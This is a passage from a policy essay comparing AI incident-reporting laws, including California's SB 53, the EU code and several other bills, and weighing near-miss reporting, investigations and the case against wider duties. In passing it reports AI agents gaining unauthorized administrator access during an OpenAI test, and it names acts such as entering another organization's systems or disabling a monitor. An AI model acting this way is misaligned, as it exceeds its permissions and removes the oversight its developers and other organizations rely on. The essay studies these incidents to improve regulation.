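| SB 315 | Developer's own framework | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Yearly audit of compliance | None known | None known |
| SB 813 | None known | None known | None known | Designates qualified assessors | None known | None known |
| AB 1405 | None known | None known | None known | Sets standards for auditors | None known | None known |
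| White House accord | Internal controls | None known | None known | Outside auditor | None known | None known |

California's yearly report will combine and anonymize incidents from all developers, so readers won't be able to tell whether one company's incidents are getting worse. The EU code requires developers to keep incident records for at least five years, which is short for detecting a gradual change in standards. Vaughan needed nearly a decade of O-ring records to show how NASA's standard for acceptable damage had shifted.

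### Near misses without harm

None of these measures creates a general duty to report near misses. The EU code comes closest, because a near miss can be grounds for updating a model's report, and the AI Office might learn of it from the update. But the developer decides whether the near miss undermined its earlier reasoning.

The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the test on June 27 would have been very unlikely to conclude that the agents' activity undermined the company's safety case or showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The legal threshold would therefore have failed, as the company's own did. A duty that applied whenever an agent gained unauthorized administrator access, regardless of how dangerous staff thought it was, would have avoided this problem.

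### Investigations without consent

The table makes outside investigation look more available than it is. Still, a developer's refusal doesn't always end an inquiry. The European Commission can now demand information and access to models, and can have models recalled. State attorneys general can investigate suspected violations, and The Next Web reported that California's was examining the Hugging Face attack after 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved.

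These officials investigate whether a company broke the law. An accident board would ask why staff carried on after a warning, even if doing so was legal, and could protect their answers from use in a lawsuit. No AI law in the table creates such a board. The Illinois auditors may have wide access, but they check compliance yearly and don't have to investigate incidents when they happen.

### The case against wider duties

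Over-reporting is the most serious practical objection. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 11 full-time staff just to read them. Those staff could grow used to the reports too. Companies might also file everything to protect themselves, which would make the few important reports harder to find.

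A law could avoid this by requiring individual reports only for a short list of acts, such as entering another organization's systems or disabling a monitor. The nuclear regulator's contractor similarly screens out most reports at the start. For other acts, developers could report counts by severity, along with the number of runs and hours the counts cover. California already requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, and these could include the counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in other industries that lawmakers could draw on, and considers both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds.

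Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, though not from incident reporting. For the largest developers, the bigger expense may be complying with several slightly different laws, a growing patchwork that Levi and colleagues warn about. A single federal standard would reduce that cost, and both California and New York let developers meet state incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules. But a weak federal standard could also override stricter state rules.

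Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets or revealing their weaknesses to attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and lets companies redact published documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. This answers most of developers' objection to reporting incidents to a regulator, but it leaves the public dependent on the regulator's judgment. If officials became used to a type of incident, outsiders would have little evidence to challenge them.

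A duty to report can make people less candid, because a report may reveal that the company broke its own framework. To make companies less afraid of reporting, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California offers no such assurance, although it fines companies for failing to report an incident, not for having one. Aviation's experience suggests going further for near misses by giving those who report them protection from enforcement, but a regulator would then sometimes learn of a violation it could not punish.
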